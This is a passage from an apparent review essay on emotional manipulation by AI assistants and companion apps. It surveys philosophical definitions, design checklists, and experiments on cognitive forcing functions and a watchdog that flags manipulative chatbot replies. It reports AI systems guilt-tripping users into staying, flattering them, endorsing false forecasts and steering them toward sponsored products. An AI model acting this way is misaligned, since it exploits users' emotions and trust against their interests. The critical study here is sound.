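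In 2016 Cass Sunstein proposed that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. An advantage of this definition is that it allows for degrees of manipulation. But Klenk objects that many harmless influences make no attempt to engage reflection. A receptionist's smile, for example, doesn't invite deliberation, and few people would say it should. Klenk also objects that we can't judge what is "sufficient" unless we already know which influences are acceptable.

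By his 2025 book, Sunstein had come to doubt that a precise definition could capture the everyday idea of manipulation. He proposes a legal right against certain forms of it and argues that an approximate definition is good enough for this. Such a definition may work for a regulator choosing which practices to ban, but it helps less with unfamiliar cases.

### Trickery and pressure

Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) defines manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should fit the situation. Shakespeare's Iago makes Othello fall short of all three norms by giving him false beliefs, fixing his attention on a handkerchief, and making him jealous without cause. The definition is especially useful for emotional design because it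 counts an unwarranted feeling as a fault in its own right, like a false belief.

Philosophers disagree about whose standards determine whether an emotional influence is manipulative. In Noggle's account, the standard is the influencer's own ideals. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) calls this the most significant account of its kind. If Janice's father makes her feel extremely guilty and thinks she ought to feel that way, he isn't manipulating her by this standard. Other philosophers apply an objective standard, by which he is manipulating her if her guilt is excessive. The influencer's ideals are hard to use as a standard for a chatbot, which may have no opinion about how guilty anyone should feel.

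The nagging teenager is a problem for this account too, since nagging applies pressure but needn't give anyone a false belief or an unwarranted feeling. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes it clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Refusing would be awkward but not overwhelmingly hard. They conclude that such pressure, which falls between persuasion and coercion, is manipulation. Pressure can't explain every case, since Iago mostly works by suggestion, but most philosophers who discuss pressure say only that it is one form of manipulation.

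Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure would cover more cases, but wouldn't explain what the two have in common. Noggle's 2025 book offers an explanation, the Mistake Account, which he also sets out in a paper announced in *Forthcoming Articles & Letters* (2026). He argues that manipulation works by getting people to make mistakes. Trickery gives them a faulty belief or feeling, while pressure gets them to act against their own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia. A user who thinks "I really should go to bed" but stays to comfort a pleading companion has made a mistake even if they believe nothing false. The doctor's patient is harder to explain, because if keeping the doctor's goodwill really is worth taking the drug, the patient has made no mistake but still seems to have been manipulated.

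Instead of a strict definition, Shlomo Cohen (2025) argues that an influence is more manipulative the more it resembles operating a machine, for example by exploiting psychological weaknesses, working covertly, or having effects the person doesn't want. No single feature is necessary. This account matches how people use the word, but two people who weigh the features differently can disagree about whether the same farewell message is manipulative.

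### Indifference to reasons

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. Someone acts manipulatively if they meet two conditions:

1. They aim to get a person to do, think or feel something by a particular method.
2. They disregard whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

A manipulator would have used the same method even if it had not shown the person any good reasons to act. The influence can be open or hidden, and the manipulator may believe that the person has excellent reasons to do what the manipulator wants. Suppose a chatbot developer tests ten farewell messages and keeps the one that prolongs conversations the most. That message might happen to remind users of something useful, but the developer chose it for the extra minutes and would have kept it even if it hadn't.

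Klenk later replaces "carelessness" with "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because the old term suggested laziness, while many manipulators plan very carefully. They are indifferent only to whether the other person comes to see a reason.

Klenk's account of manipulation is very broad. Under it, a father who gets a small child to put on shoes by making it a race is acting manipulatively, and so are many well-meaning designers of nudges. Klenk accepts this because he doesn't think manipulation is wrong by definition. We can therefore use his account to identify manipulative acts, but we need a separate argument to show which are wrong.

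### Is manipulation always wrong?

Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is hidden. Marcia Baron defends a presumption against manipulation that circumstances can cancel or outweigh. A playwright who plays on the audience's emotions does nothing wrong, so the presumption is cancelled. The interrogator does something regrettable for a good enough reason, so it is outweighed. Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is even typically bad, because people constantly use mild forms of it to put each other at ease. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right.

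*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two reasons why manipulation is wrong. The first, from Kant's ethics, is that it insults people's dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. The second concerns welfare. Manipulators replace the choices of people who know their own lives with the choices of outsiders who know less. An assistant that remembers years of someone's conversations may know more about that person's life than most outsiders do, which weakens the argument from welfare but not the one from dignity.

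Klenk and Hancock argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous. They conclude that researchers have to test whether a manipulative technology reduces autonomy, rather than assume it does, as many critics of online manipulation do. The farewell experiments on companion apps show that an appeal can delay people from leaving, but they don't measure whether people lose any lasting ability to run their own lives.

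### When does a feeling fit the facts?

An emotional appeal isn't manipulative just because it is emotional. Asking "How would you feel if he did that to you?" appeals to feeling, but it is also one of the oldest forms of moral argument. The usual defence of such appeals is that emotions can respond to reasons. *From knowing too little to knowing too much* (Farina, 2026) describes the philosopher Christine Tappolet's view that emotions are perceptions of value. They make what we care about more noticeable when we decide what to do. A person who feels afraid on hearing that their mole has changed shape has noticed that their health may be in danger.

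On this view, an emotional appeal is legitimate if the feeling fits the facts. For an appeal to fear, the danger has to be real and the fear should be in proportion to it. Noggle's norm for emotions expresses the same idea, since it identifies manipulation by emotions that don't fit.

But the facts alone don't always determine which emotions are fitting. Janice and her father could agree on the crime figures for New York and still disagree about how guilty an adult should feel for worrying her parents. A developer who trained an assistant to evoke only fitting emotions would have to answer many such questions on behalf of its users.

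A feeling can also fit the facts a person has heard but not all the relevant facts. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who tries to keep you from boarding a plane by telling you about real, recent crashes. Fear is an appropriate response to a crash, but strong fear is out of proportion to the risk of an ordinary flight. Noggle can fairly answer that the speaker has directed your attention to the wrong thing, but then we have to know what the speaker left out, as well as what they said, to judge an appeal.

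A deeper objection is that people may not be able to check their own feelings reliably. Farina also describes a stronger view, associated with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, that a moral judgement is a feeling and that people reason afterwards to justify it. If so, asking users to consider whether their guilt is warranted may only lead them to defend the feeling. Farina concludes that software able to steer someone's emotions could control their decisions. This conclusion depends on a disputed theory of moral judgement, and Farina is mainly concerned with future systems that recognise emotions accurately. Farina also accepts that such systems could help people, for instance by warning someone who wants to control their anger.

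#### A speaker who may feel nothing

The political theorist Keith Dowding proposes that persuaders in a democracy should not appeal to emotions they don't share. Under this rule, every emotional appeal by a chatbot that feels nothing would be illegitimate. The rule seems too strict even for people. A doctor who has given the same warning a thousand times may no longer feel alarm, but can still properly tell a patient that a symptom is worth worrying about. The patient's fear is about the symptom, so it can be appropriate whether or not the doctor shares it.

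Emotional appeals about the speaker, such as "I need you," invite pity or guilt, which are appropriate only if the speaker has the need. If an AI companion has no needs, the user's guilt is misplaced, however gently the appeal is worded. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system could have feelings, but that uncertainty doesn't give the developer good grounds for telling a particular user that the character will suffer without them.

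Some claims of feeling are about the world as well as the speaker. A friend's "I'm worried about this contract" is evidence, because a worried friend has usually noticed something. In Picard's example, the late colleague's harried apology similarly suggests that she tried to be on time. An assistant's "I'm worried" could also be evidence if the assistant wrote it only about risky contracts. If it writes the same thing about every contract, the user's worry is a response to the assistant's habitual wording rather than to any risk in the contract.

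An AI assistant can claim a feeling it doesn't have and still evoke a fitting one in the user. If an assistant that feels no pride tells someone who passed an exam "I'm so proud of you," the user may take deserved pride in passing. The sentence misleads the user about the assistant but not about the achievement. Saying "You earned this" would avoid the false claim.

### When is a nudge manipulative?

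Nudges leave people's options open, but philosophers disagree about whether that is enough to respect their choices. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argued in 2010 that it isn't, because a nudge that exploits flaws in people's decision-making reduces their control over their own judgement.

An AI interface has to use some tone, but that doesn't justify choosing the one that gets anxious users to upgrade. Defenders of nudging often reply that somebody has to arrange the options somehow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on a crowded subway train. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

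Yashar Saghai argues that a true nudge must also be easy to resist, meaning that people can notice the influence and hold back their response without much effort. Whether a cue counts as a nudge therefore depends on the user. A chatbot's "You're leaving already?" is easy to ignore for someone with a train to catch, but perhaps not for someone who has spoken to nobody else all week.

Martin Wilkinson defines manipulation as intentionally influencing people by methods that pervert their choices. He argues that some nudges do this, but that consent can make such influence compatible with autonomy. Someone who asks a language app to make them feel guilty about skipping practice has chosen guilt as a tool, but hasn't consented to being made to feel guilty about cancelling the subscription.

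Neil Levy defends nudges by arguing that they often give people reasons. A default can work as an implicit recommendation, and it is reasonable to take advice from someone who probably knows more than you do. An assistant's enthusiasm for one of three insurance policies might also serve as advice. But advice is a good reason only if it depends on what is good for the person receiving it. If the company trained the assistant to be most enthusiastic about the policy with the highest commission, a user who trusts that enthusiasm is reasoning sensibly, but the enthusiasm doesn't show which policy is best for them.

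Pelle Guldborg Hansen and Andreas Maaløe Jespersen sort nudges into four groups, based on whether the person could reasonably be expected to see what the nudge is for and how it works, and whether it acts on automatic thinking, which is fast and effortless, or on reflective thinking. Emotional cues can fall into any of the four groups.

| | Acts on automatic thinking | Acts on reflective thinking |
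|---|---|---|
| Transparent | A meditation app says it will help the user calm down, then speaks slowly and softly. | An email assistant asks, "This sounds angry. How will your sister feel when she reads it?" |
| Not transparent | A companion's voice becomes slightly sadder whenever the user seems about to leave. | A shopping assistant asks, "Would you regret missing this?", but only about products that earn it a commission. |

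Hansen and Jespersen call a nudge manipulative only if it isn't transparent. Getting people to reflect isn't enough to make a nudge transparent. The shopping assistant's question, for example, gets people to think about regret but hides why they are being prompted to do so for that product.

Transparency has limits, though. Conti and colleagues cited research in which telling people about a nudge did not change its effect on them. An explanation may therefore let users object to a cue or turn it off without making them less susceptible while it is on.

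### Manipulation that nobody intended

A model can pick up manipulative tactics that nobody intended, either from its training text or from training for engagement. Carroll and colleagues point out that human raters may also approve of wrong answers that sound authoritative, which would teach the model to sound that way. Longer-term goals create more opportunities for manipulation, because a system can't get someone addicted with a single recommendation but might with many.

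Carroll and colleagues analyse manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, hiddenness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its score in training, though it may never learn to act on that incentive. It has intent, in their sense, if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. Intent in this sense doesn't require consciousness. One sign of it would be that the system adapts to keep its influence, as when an AI companion switches from appeals to guilt to appeals to curiosity with users who ignore the guilt.

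Defining manipulation is difficult whether or not the definition requires intent. If it does, we need a way to measure intent in a language model, and researchers haven't agreed on one. If it doesn't, it may cover accidents, such as a system that tries a harmful tactic once while exploring at random and never repeats it. Classifying all intentional influence as manipulation would also include legitimate teaching tools, such as a program that chooses the order of maths exercises, which is useful only because it changes what students believe.

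Philosophers had reasons to loosen the requirement that manipulation be intentional before chatbots became common. Baron argues that a person can manipulate through recklessness, by wanting a result and not caring how they get it. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents seem designed to make the relatives feel guilty, although Joan doesn't consciously intend this.

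Suppose software tries out different notifications, keeps whichever ones bring users back, and settles on messages we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Klenk's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* focuses on whether an influence is accidental, not on whether anyone intended it. These notifications aren't accidental, because the software kept them for their effect. They also fit the indifference account unusually well, because the selection process doesn't test whether a message shows users a reason to return.

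That still leaves the question of who is responsible. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several places to look for an AI system's intention, including the aims of its designers, of the product and of its user. For emotional cues, it seems most practical to ask instead whether the harm was foreseeable, as courts do in negligence cases. A company might not foresee that a model trained for long conversations will plead with users, but once its own tests show this happening, it can no longer call the pleas accidental.

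#### Judging by the effect

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) counts a statement as manipulative if it tends to move people's choices away from those they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. The influence doesn't have to be intentional or hidden. Under semi-ideal conditions, a person has been given all the relevant publicly available information and has had enough time to think, but doesn't have to be especially rational. Researchers can therefore approximate these conditions in an experiment without first deciding what is good for people.

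Suppose 20 out of 100 users would buy an AI companion's premium plan without prompting, and 35 buy it after an emotional sales pitch. Researchers then give another 100 similar users the full terms, independent reviews and a week to consider. If only 10 of them endorse buying the plan, the pitch is manipulative because it moved people away from their considered choice. If 40 endorse it, the pitch moved people closer to that choice and isn't manipulative.

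Tarsney acknowledges that evaluating even one model this way would take thousands of hours of human work. The definition also has some odd results. An honest mistake about a train time counts as manipulative if it makes people take the wrong train. Tarsney can accept this, because the aim is to hold AI to a stricter standard than people, and passengers need protection from bad information whatever its cause. A companion that uses guilt to get people to bed on time isn't manipulative as long as they would endorse the bedtime, which is harder to accept. Renzo would object that they went to bed for the wrong reason, but Tarsney deliberately judges influence by its results rather than the mental process it uses.

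### Where the accounts agree and disagree

The table applies five of the accounts to four cases. In the last two cases, the developer chose the cue only because tests showed that it worked.

| Case | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure | Indifference | Tarsney's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To help a user decide, an assistant truthfully says that a changing mole is worth worrying about | No | No | No | No | No |
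| An assistant invents a deadline to frighten a user into buying a plan they would reject on reflection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "I need you!" delays a user who sees the tactic but still feels guilty and would rather have left | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An app secretly softens its voice to get a tired user to bed, as the user would want | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |

The accounts agree about the first two cases, so we can condemn an invented deadline and approve an honest warning without settling the definition. The third case is manipulation on every account except the hidden-influence view, which excludes it because the user can see what is happening. In the fourth, the accounts disagree about whether a good result and a fitting feeling excuse a method the user doesn't know about.

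These disagreements affect what a developer should do. If manipulation has to be hidden, a notice saying "This character is designed to keep you chatting" would stop the plea from being manipulative. It might not on the trickery account, because a user can read the notice and still feel guilty about leaving someone who doesn't exist. Klenk also warns that the hidden-influence view makes it tempting to teach the public to spot manipulation, when it would be better to stop the people responsible.

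Barnhill suggests that in practical ethics we often don't need to agree on a definition of manipulation. We can identify the feature that prompted the accusation and ask whether it is a problem. In the companion's plea, the feature is guilt about a need that the developer has no good reason to think is real. In the bedtime voice, it is secrecy, which the developer could remove by asking the user first.

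## How can a designer check an interface and protect users' judgement?

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, but their accounts can still help a designer decide whether to keep a compliment or a farewell message. Each account gives the designer something to look for, such as a false belief or a tactic the user can't see.

### How designers and users draw the line

Sánchez Chamorro, Bongard-Blanchy and Koenig (2023), in *Ethical Tensions in UX Design Practice*, asked 22 professional designers in eight groups to get website visitors to sign up for a newsletter. Half the groups worked for an imaginary human rights charity and half for an imaginary fast-fashion company. The designers mostly used incentives and "sticky" interfaces, which hold visitors' attention. They judged their ideas by trust, transparency and users' freedom to choose, but had no thorough method for doing so. Most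 wanted to put users first but felt limited by circumstances.

Sánchez Chamorro and colleagues also classify influence by how visible and how strong it is. In their scheme, persuasion is visible and gentle, coercion is visible and strong, and manipulation is hidden. They treat emotional appeals as a subtle technique and note that it is unclear how easily users can resist them. An AI companion that openly begs the user to stay is hard to classify under this scheme, because the plea is visible but not gentle.

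For *Computers as Bad Social Actors* (2023), Alberts, Lyngs and Van Kleek surveyed 80 smartphone users in August 2022, before ChatGPT came out, about software that had spoken to them in ways they disliked. Eleven of them then kept a diary of irritating notifications for up to a week. Besides guilt-tripping and nagging, people disliked software that pretended to care (a complaint from 39% of those surveyed) and messages that ignored their situation. For example, an app told one person, who was proud of climbing a mountain for the first time, that they had reached 73% of their step goal.

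About 61% of survey respondents wanted neutral, to-the-point language by default. The survey was about bad experiences, so it doesn't show that most people dislike friendly software. In later workshops, one group thought a casual, friendly tone would suit a tutoring chatbot for young children.

*On manipulation by emotional AI* reports what British adults think of technology that reads emotions, based on ten focus groups and a survey of 2,068 people. Large majorities worried about manipulation through social media and through toys that respond to a child's face and voice. In the focus groups, people objected that such products covertly exploit users' weaknesses.

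### Six questions about a cue

A designer can ask these questions about any emotional cue:

1. Does it imply anything false? The trickery account supports this question, since it identifies manipulation by the faulty beliefs it produces.
2. Does the feeling fit the facts? This also comes from the trickery account.
3. Would it still work if its purpose were disclosed? The hidden-influence account supports this one.
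4. Can the user easily resist it or switch it off? This comes from the pressure account and from Saghai's view that a true nudge is easy to resist.
5. Whose goal does it serve? The definition of a dark pattern supports this question, and Klenk's indifference account adds a check on whether the designer chose the cue because it shows users a reason or only because it raised a number.
6. What does it do to accuracy and later regret? This comes from Tarsney's test of whether people would endorse their choice on reflection.

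#### False beliefs about the assistant

A cue can mislead people without stating anything false. Bhat and Long (2025), in *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, call a reply emotionally plausible if it feels appropriate, attuned or human-like, whether or not the system understands emotion. Emotional truth is the user's continuing awareness that the system doesn't feel or understand anything, even if its replies are comforting. They call plausibility without that awareness "affective misinformation".

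In early 2025, Bhat sent the same ten prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Pi, Character.AI and Replika. The prompts ranged from a question about the weather to "I'm feeling lonely". Bhat recorded cues such as typing animations, affirming phrases, personal names and references to earlier conversations. In one exchange, a Character.AI chatbot responded to violent thoughts with warm encouragement. One person interpreted all 60 interactions, so the audit shows that these cues existed but not how users interpreted them.

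Emotional truth depends on the user, so a designer can't establish it by inspecting the screen. A designer could test it by asking people, after a week with an assistant, whether it thinks about them between conversations. Even if they correctly say no, the cues could still affect them. Bhat and Long cite research in which schoolchildren called ChatGPT "supportive" and "understanding" while acknowledging that it was artificial.

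One proposal gives designers five principles: correct comforting illusions, mark the system as artificial, show uncertainty, show how the system produces its replies, and use the interface to teach people about AI. The proposal includes no tests of these principles. One of its examples is a notice telling users that the system generates responses instantly but shows them slowly. Language models produce text piece by piece, so that notice would itself often be false.

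#### Feelings, disclosure and motives

A designer has to look at what prompted a feeling to judge whether it is appropriate. Genç and colleagues warn that gloomy language can exploit people by making them feel bad enough to comply, although donations barely differed in their experiment. Sadness about a species that is dying out is appropriate, but a chatbot that sounds equally hopeless about every cause gives people no information about which one needs money.

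Designers can find cues that depend on secrecy by imagining that they had to disclose them. Most companies would be embarrassed to say, "We play this sound because it makes people spend more." Actually disclosing a cue is a weaker protection. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping experiment in which fewer than a quarter of people noticed that an assistant was steering them towards sponsored products, and "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the effect. In another experiment, people who correctly identified the steering still often chose the promoted option. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, telling people that advice came from an AI did not weaken the effect of its agreement.

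Users can't tell from an assistant's kind tone whose goals it serves. *AI and My Values* (2026) uses the term "weaponized empathy" for replies that sound caring but are optimised to steer people or extract information, and notes that a system can mirror someone's values while acting against their interests. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes holding conversational AI to a fiduciary duty, like the one a lawyer owes a client. Under that standard, developers would disclose conflicts of interest and stop judging their products purely by engagement. A designer can start by checking which metric the team used when it decided to keep a cue.

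### Where the questions conflict

Making users feel guilty about leaving a companion may work just as well after the company explains the purpose of the guilt. The cue then passes the question about disclosure, but it does so because users find it hard to resist, which makes it fail another question. A designer who relied on disclosure alone would approve the most powerful appeals, since they are the most likely to keep working after they are explained.

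Honesty and good results can also conflict. An assistant that invents a tax deadline might save a disorganised user from a fine. The invention serves the user's goal, and the user may be glad of it afterwards, but the deadline is false and the facts don't justify the fear it causes. The designer could avoid the conflict by having the assistant state the real deadline and offer an earlier reminder.

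Serving people's long-term goals can mean overriding what they want in the moment. One participant in a survey by Alberts and colleagues disliked a phone's bedtime reminder because it made them feel bad for not being ready to sleep. Another said that designers can't assume too much about people's well-being. If a designer checks whose goal the reminder serves, the answer would count in its favour, but the answer to whether the user can easily turn it off might not.

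Adding up the answers therefore doesn't work. A false medical claim is reason enough to reject a reply, even one that passes every other question, but a slightly exaggerated "I'm delighted for you" may only need rewording.

### Seven examples

The table is based on the assumptions that the two agreeing café replies come from an assistant that learned to please people and that the streak belongs to someone who chose to learn Spanish. The grieving user gets the reply, "I'm so sorry about your mother. I'm here for you."

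| Cue | Implies anything false? | Feeling fits? | Works if disclosed? | Easy to resist? | Whose goal? | Accuracy and regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café: warm, accurate | Claims excitement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Owner's | Correct, regret unlikely |
| Café: warm, agreeing | Claims excitement, confirms a false forecast | No | Probably not | Only if the owner rechecks | Company's | Wrong, regret likely |
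| Café: neutral, accurate | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Owner's | Correct, regret unlikely |
| Café: neutral, agreeing | Confirms a false forecast | No | Probably not | Only if the owner rechecks | Company's | Wrong, regret likely |
| "One more thing" farewell | Yes, if nothing useful follows | Only if the news is worth hearing | Unclear | For most people | Company's | Delays leaving, regret unknown |
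| Study streak | No, if it counts real study | Pride does, dread may not | Yes | If the learner can pause it | Both | Depends on what it counts |
| Reply to grief | Suggests someone is present | Yes | Probably | Harder in distress | Possibly both | Long-term effect unknown |

The designer should reject both café replies that agree with the user. Deleting the compliment from the warm one would just produce the neutral one, which is equally wrong. The warm, accurate reply needs only a small change, such as replacing "I'm excited for you" with "Good luck with the café".

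The farewell would be acceptable if it gave the news immediately and let the user leave. The streak is a reasonable aid if it counts words recalled rather than visits to the app, and if the learner can pause it for illness. In the reply to grief, "I'm so sorry" is a conventional phrase that few people would take as a report of the assistant's feelings. "You can write here whenever it helps" would offer much the same comfort as "I'm here for you" without suggesting that anyone is waiting.

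### A case that stays open

Suppose a widower writes to an assistant about his wife every evening for two months. He knows the assistant is software, and its replies are kind and contain no false claims. His sadness is in proportion to his loss, and he says the conversations help him sleep. He has also stopped phoning his sister, which could be because of the assistant or his grief. The company earns more from people who come back every evening.

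A designer could add a reminder such as "I do not have feelings", which is close to one that Bhat and Long suggest. They accept that such reminders can be uncomfortable but argue that the long-term benefit outweighs the discomfort. Their claim is a prediction, and it is weakest for users who already know what is in the reminder. Those users might feel rebuked, but they might also have begun to forget it.

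Alternatively, the assistant could ask whether he has talked to his sister lately. A friend might ask the same thing, but some users would see it as mothering. The six questions can't establish whether the evenings are helping him recover or replacing people who could help him more. He may not know either, and his answer might change in a year. A company could follow many bereaved users and compare different versions of the assistant, but even a good average result wouldn't settle what is best for this man.

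### Making people think first

Even a reply that passes the six questions can be wrong, so designers also need ways to make people think about an answer before accepting it. Cognitive forcing functions are features that do this by interrupting people. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations. It misidentified the ingredient a quarter of the time.

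One of the designs hid the AI's suggestion until people clicked a button. Another had them decide alone and then revise their answer, and the last made them wait 30 seconds. These are the results for the ingredient to remove, on questions where the AI was wrong:

| | Followed the AI's mistake | Chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown at once | 64% | 8% |
| Forcing design | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

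Forcing people to think undid a little under half of the harm from the AI's mistakes. On a stricter measure, which also required the best replacement, forcing reduced how often people followed the AI's mistakes only from 30% to 26%, which was not statistically significant. Across all the questions, including those the AI got right, people did better with AI than without it, and forcing made no difference to how well they did.

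People rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. People who liked and trusted a design more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that chose between designs by satisfaction alone could easily drop the more protective one.

During the 30-second wait, people saw the message "AI is processing the image", although the suggestions came from a simulation the researchers had prepared. A product that copied this would mislead users to protect their judgement. "Take 30 seconds to form your own view" would be honest, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would work as well.

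#### Later tests

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to longer AI output. They gave 214 people five writing tasks in which an AI had produced a plan and a draft. Three of the plans contained a mistake, such as a missing step. Before giving feedback, one group identified the assumptions behind the plan, a second considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

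People prompted to look for assumptions missed the fewest mistakes. The abstract says that this prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance", but its advantage was significant only over the "what if" prompt, not over having no prompt.

The paper's results for overall accuracy contradict each other. The assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback in the simple comparison, but appears to be the least accurate in a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks. The model reverses the order of all four groups and also which tasks were harder, so it may be predicting mistakes rather than accuracy. If so, the model is evidence that the assumptions prompt helps, but the paper would need correcting before a designer could rely on it.

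People rated doing both exercises as more helpful than doing either alone, but doing both did not produce significantly better feedback than no exercise. Users' impressions are therefore a poor basis for choosing a prompt.

Other tests have had mixed results. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs were least helpful to people who don't enjoy thinking hard. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes research in which people who had enough time thought more critically if they began a task alone before getting AI help.

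Making answers easier to check may be better than making people work harder. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also describe five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A café assistant could show the forecast as a short sum with a line for each cost. An owner could notice a missing line for ingredients much more easily than the same omission in a paragraph of confident advice.

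### Stating uncertainty and offering counter-evidence

In one version of the meal experiment, the AI stated its confidence whenever it was unsure, but Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between this and an ordinary explanation. A confidence percentage helps only if it is accurate, meaning that about 70% of the answers marked "70% confident" are right. For the café forecast, the note "This leaves out ingredients" would be far more useful than a general warning that the assistant can make mistakes.

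Bhat and Long recommend confidence bars and cite a study in which showing uncertainty increased trust, especially among people who began with a negative view of AI. But a confidence bar that increases trust may also lead people to check an assistant's answers less, even when it is wrong.

Counter-evidence by default means an assistant raises the best reasons against a user's view without being asked. The evidence that this helps is mostly indirect. In Batista and Griffiths' number game, random examples helped people more than examples chosen to contradict their guesses. An assistant should therefore aim for representative evidence. If the café owner asks about similar cafés, it should describe a fair sample instead of three successes or three failures.

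People may not enjoy this. Users were less satisfied with Naveed and Fain's objective chatbot than with the default version, and Rathje and colleagues found that people considered disagreeable chatbots biased. Asking questions may be a gentler way to get people to examine a claim. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged the logic of statements better when an AI asked them questions than when it gave explanations. The café owner might find the mistake if the AI asked, "What does each customer's food cost you?", without being told that the plan is wrong.

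### Tone settings and break reminders

Some users want to choose how software talks to them. In a survey by Alberts and colleagues, about 13% of respondents asked for more control, and one wanted to be able to tell an app, "please just remind me and that's enough". A setting for warmth or enthusiasm would let a grieving person and someone debugging a spreadsheet choose different tones.

Developers who offer a warmth setting need to test accuracy at every level, because GPT-4o-mini did worse on trivia questions when Shi and colleagues told it to be warm. A colder tone also won't stop a model from agreeing too readily. If the setting changes how readily the model agrees as well as its tone, many users may choose the version that flatters them, as a small majority did in Ibrahim and colleagues' blind comparison. The safest design would let users adjust how friendly the wording is while the developer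 keeps the standard of accuracy constant.

The case for break reminders is also indirect. Fang and colleagues linked heavier use of ChatGPT to loneliness, but their trial can't show that shorter sessions would help. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that people pay less attention to a security warning each time they see it, although changing its appearance slows the decline. People also ignore security warnings more when the warnings interrupt a task. A break reminder is therefore more likely to work after the assistant finishes a task than in the middle of a sentence. "You've been here for two hours" would also be less likely to make people feel guilty than "Shouldn't you be in bed?"

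A reminder to take a break helps if people who want to stop do so more often and are glad the next day that they did. The number of people who click "Take a break" would be a poor measure of its success.

### A watchdog for manipulative replies

Poonsiriwong and colleagues built a separate program that reads a chatbot's replies and warns the user about suspected manipulation. Its mascot, a cartoon dog, sits beside the conversation and barks. In their experiment, 150 Americans used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation about social media. The chatbot had instructions to use a manipulative tactic, such as flattery, invented memories or favouring one brand, in ten of its 28 replies. The researchers counted how often people accepted the suggestions that came with these tactics.

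| Protection | Accepted the steered suggestions |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing on the tactics beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Warning that users could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the warning that people could dismiss made a statistically significant difference compared with no protection. The warning that required a written reply did not, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. However, the two warnings did not differ significantly from each other, and with 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

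The clearest evidence that the warnings improved decisions comes from the hotel choice. The chatbot praised a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. Half of the unprotected group chose it, compared with 13% of those who got the dismissable warning. For most of the other suggestions, accepting wasn't clearly a mistake. For example, the chatbot might have complimented the user and then recommended a good museum. Lower acceptance of these suggestions could reflect better judgement or a general suspicion of the chatbot.

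The warnings worked without making people more likely to point out manipulation. Participants could flag any reply they thought was manipulative, but 80% never flagged any of the scripted tactics. Flattery was especially hard to spot. People flagged only 4% of the flattering replies, and they accepted 77% of the suggestions that came with them. An intervention can apparently change a decision even if people can't say what was wrong.

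False alarms are a serious problem. On average, the program would have warned people with the dismissable version about 13 times in 28 replies, and about four of those warnings would have been about replies the researchers had not scripted as manipulative. Human coders found very little manipulation in such replies, so most of those four were probably mistakes. Daily users might soon learn to ignore the dog or start to distrust good advice. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite earlier research in which a faulty monitor led people away from accurate information.

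*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents another interface for this purpose. It shows users a mandatory notice, then lets them choose whether to open further explanations, which name the tactic in a reply and the hidden incentive it may serve. The interface also keeps a record over the whole conversation. This could be useful against companion apps, because one "I missed you" may seem harmless, but 40 in a month show a pattern.

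Many of these remedies are nudges themselves. A dismissable warning, a break reminder and a button that hides the AI's answer all steer people without taking options away. A tone setting gives people a choice, but its default is a nudge because many will never change it. A compulsory written reply is more than a nudge because people can't continue without it. The watchdog also uses emotional design. The researchers chose an approachable cartoon dog partly because cute warnings attract attention.

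The six questions therefore apply to protective features too. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe their monitor as a second layer of persuasion on top of the chatbot's, and warn that a company with the wrong incentives could use one to steer people. They want independent auditors to check both the monitor and the chatbot. They also want the monitor to run on the user's device, because it has to read every message and could otherwise show a company which users are easiest to influence.

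## What do laws and developers' own rules forbid?

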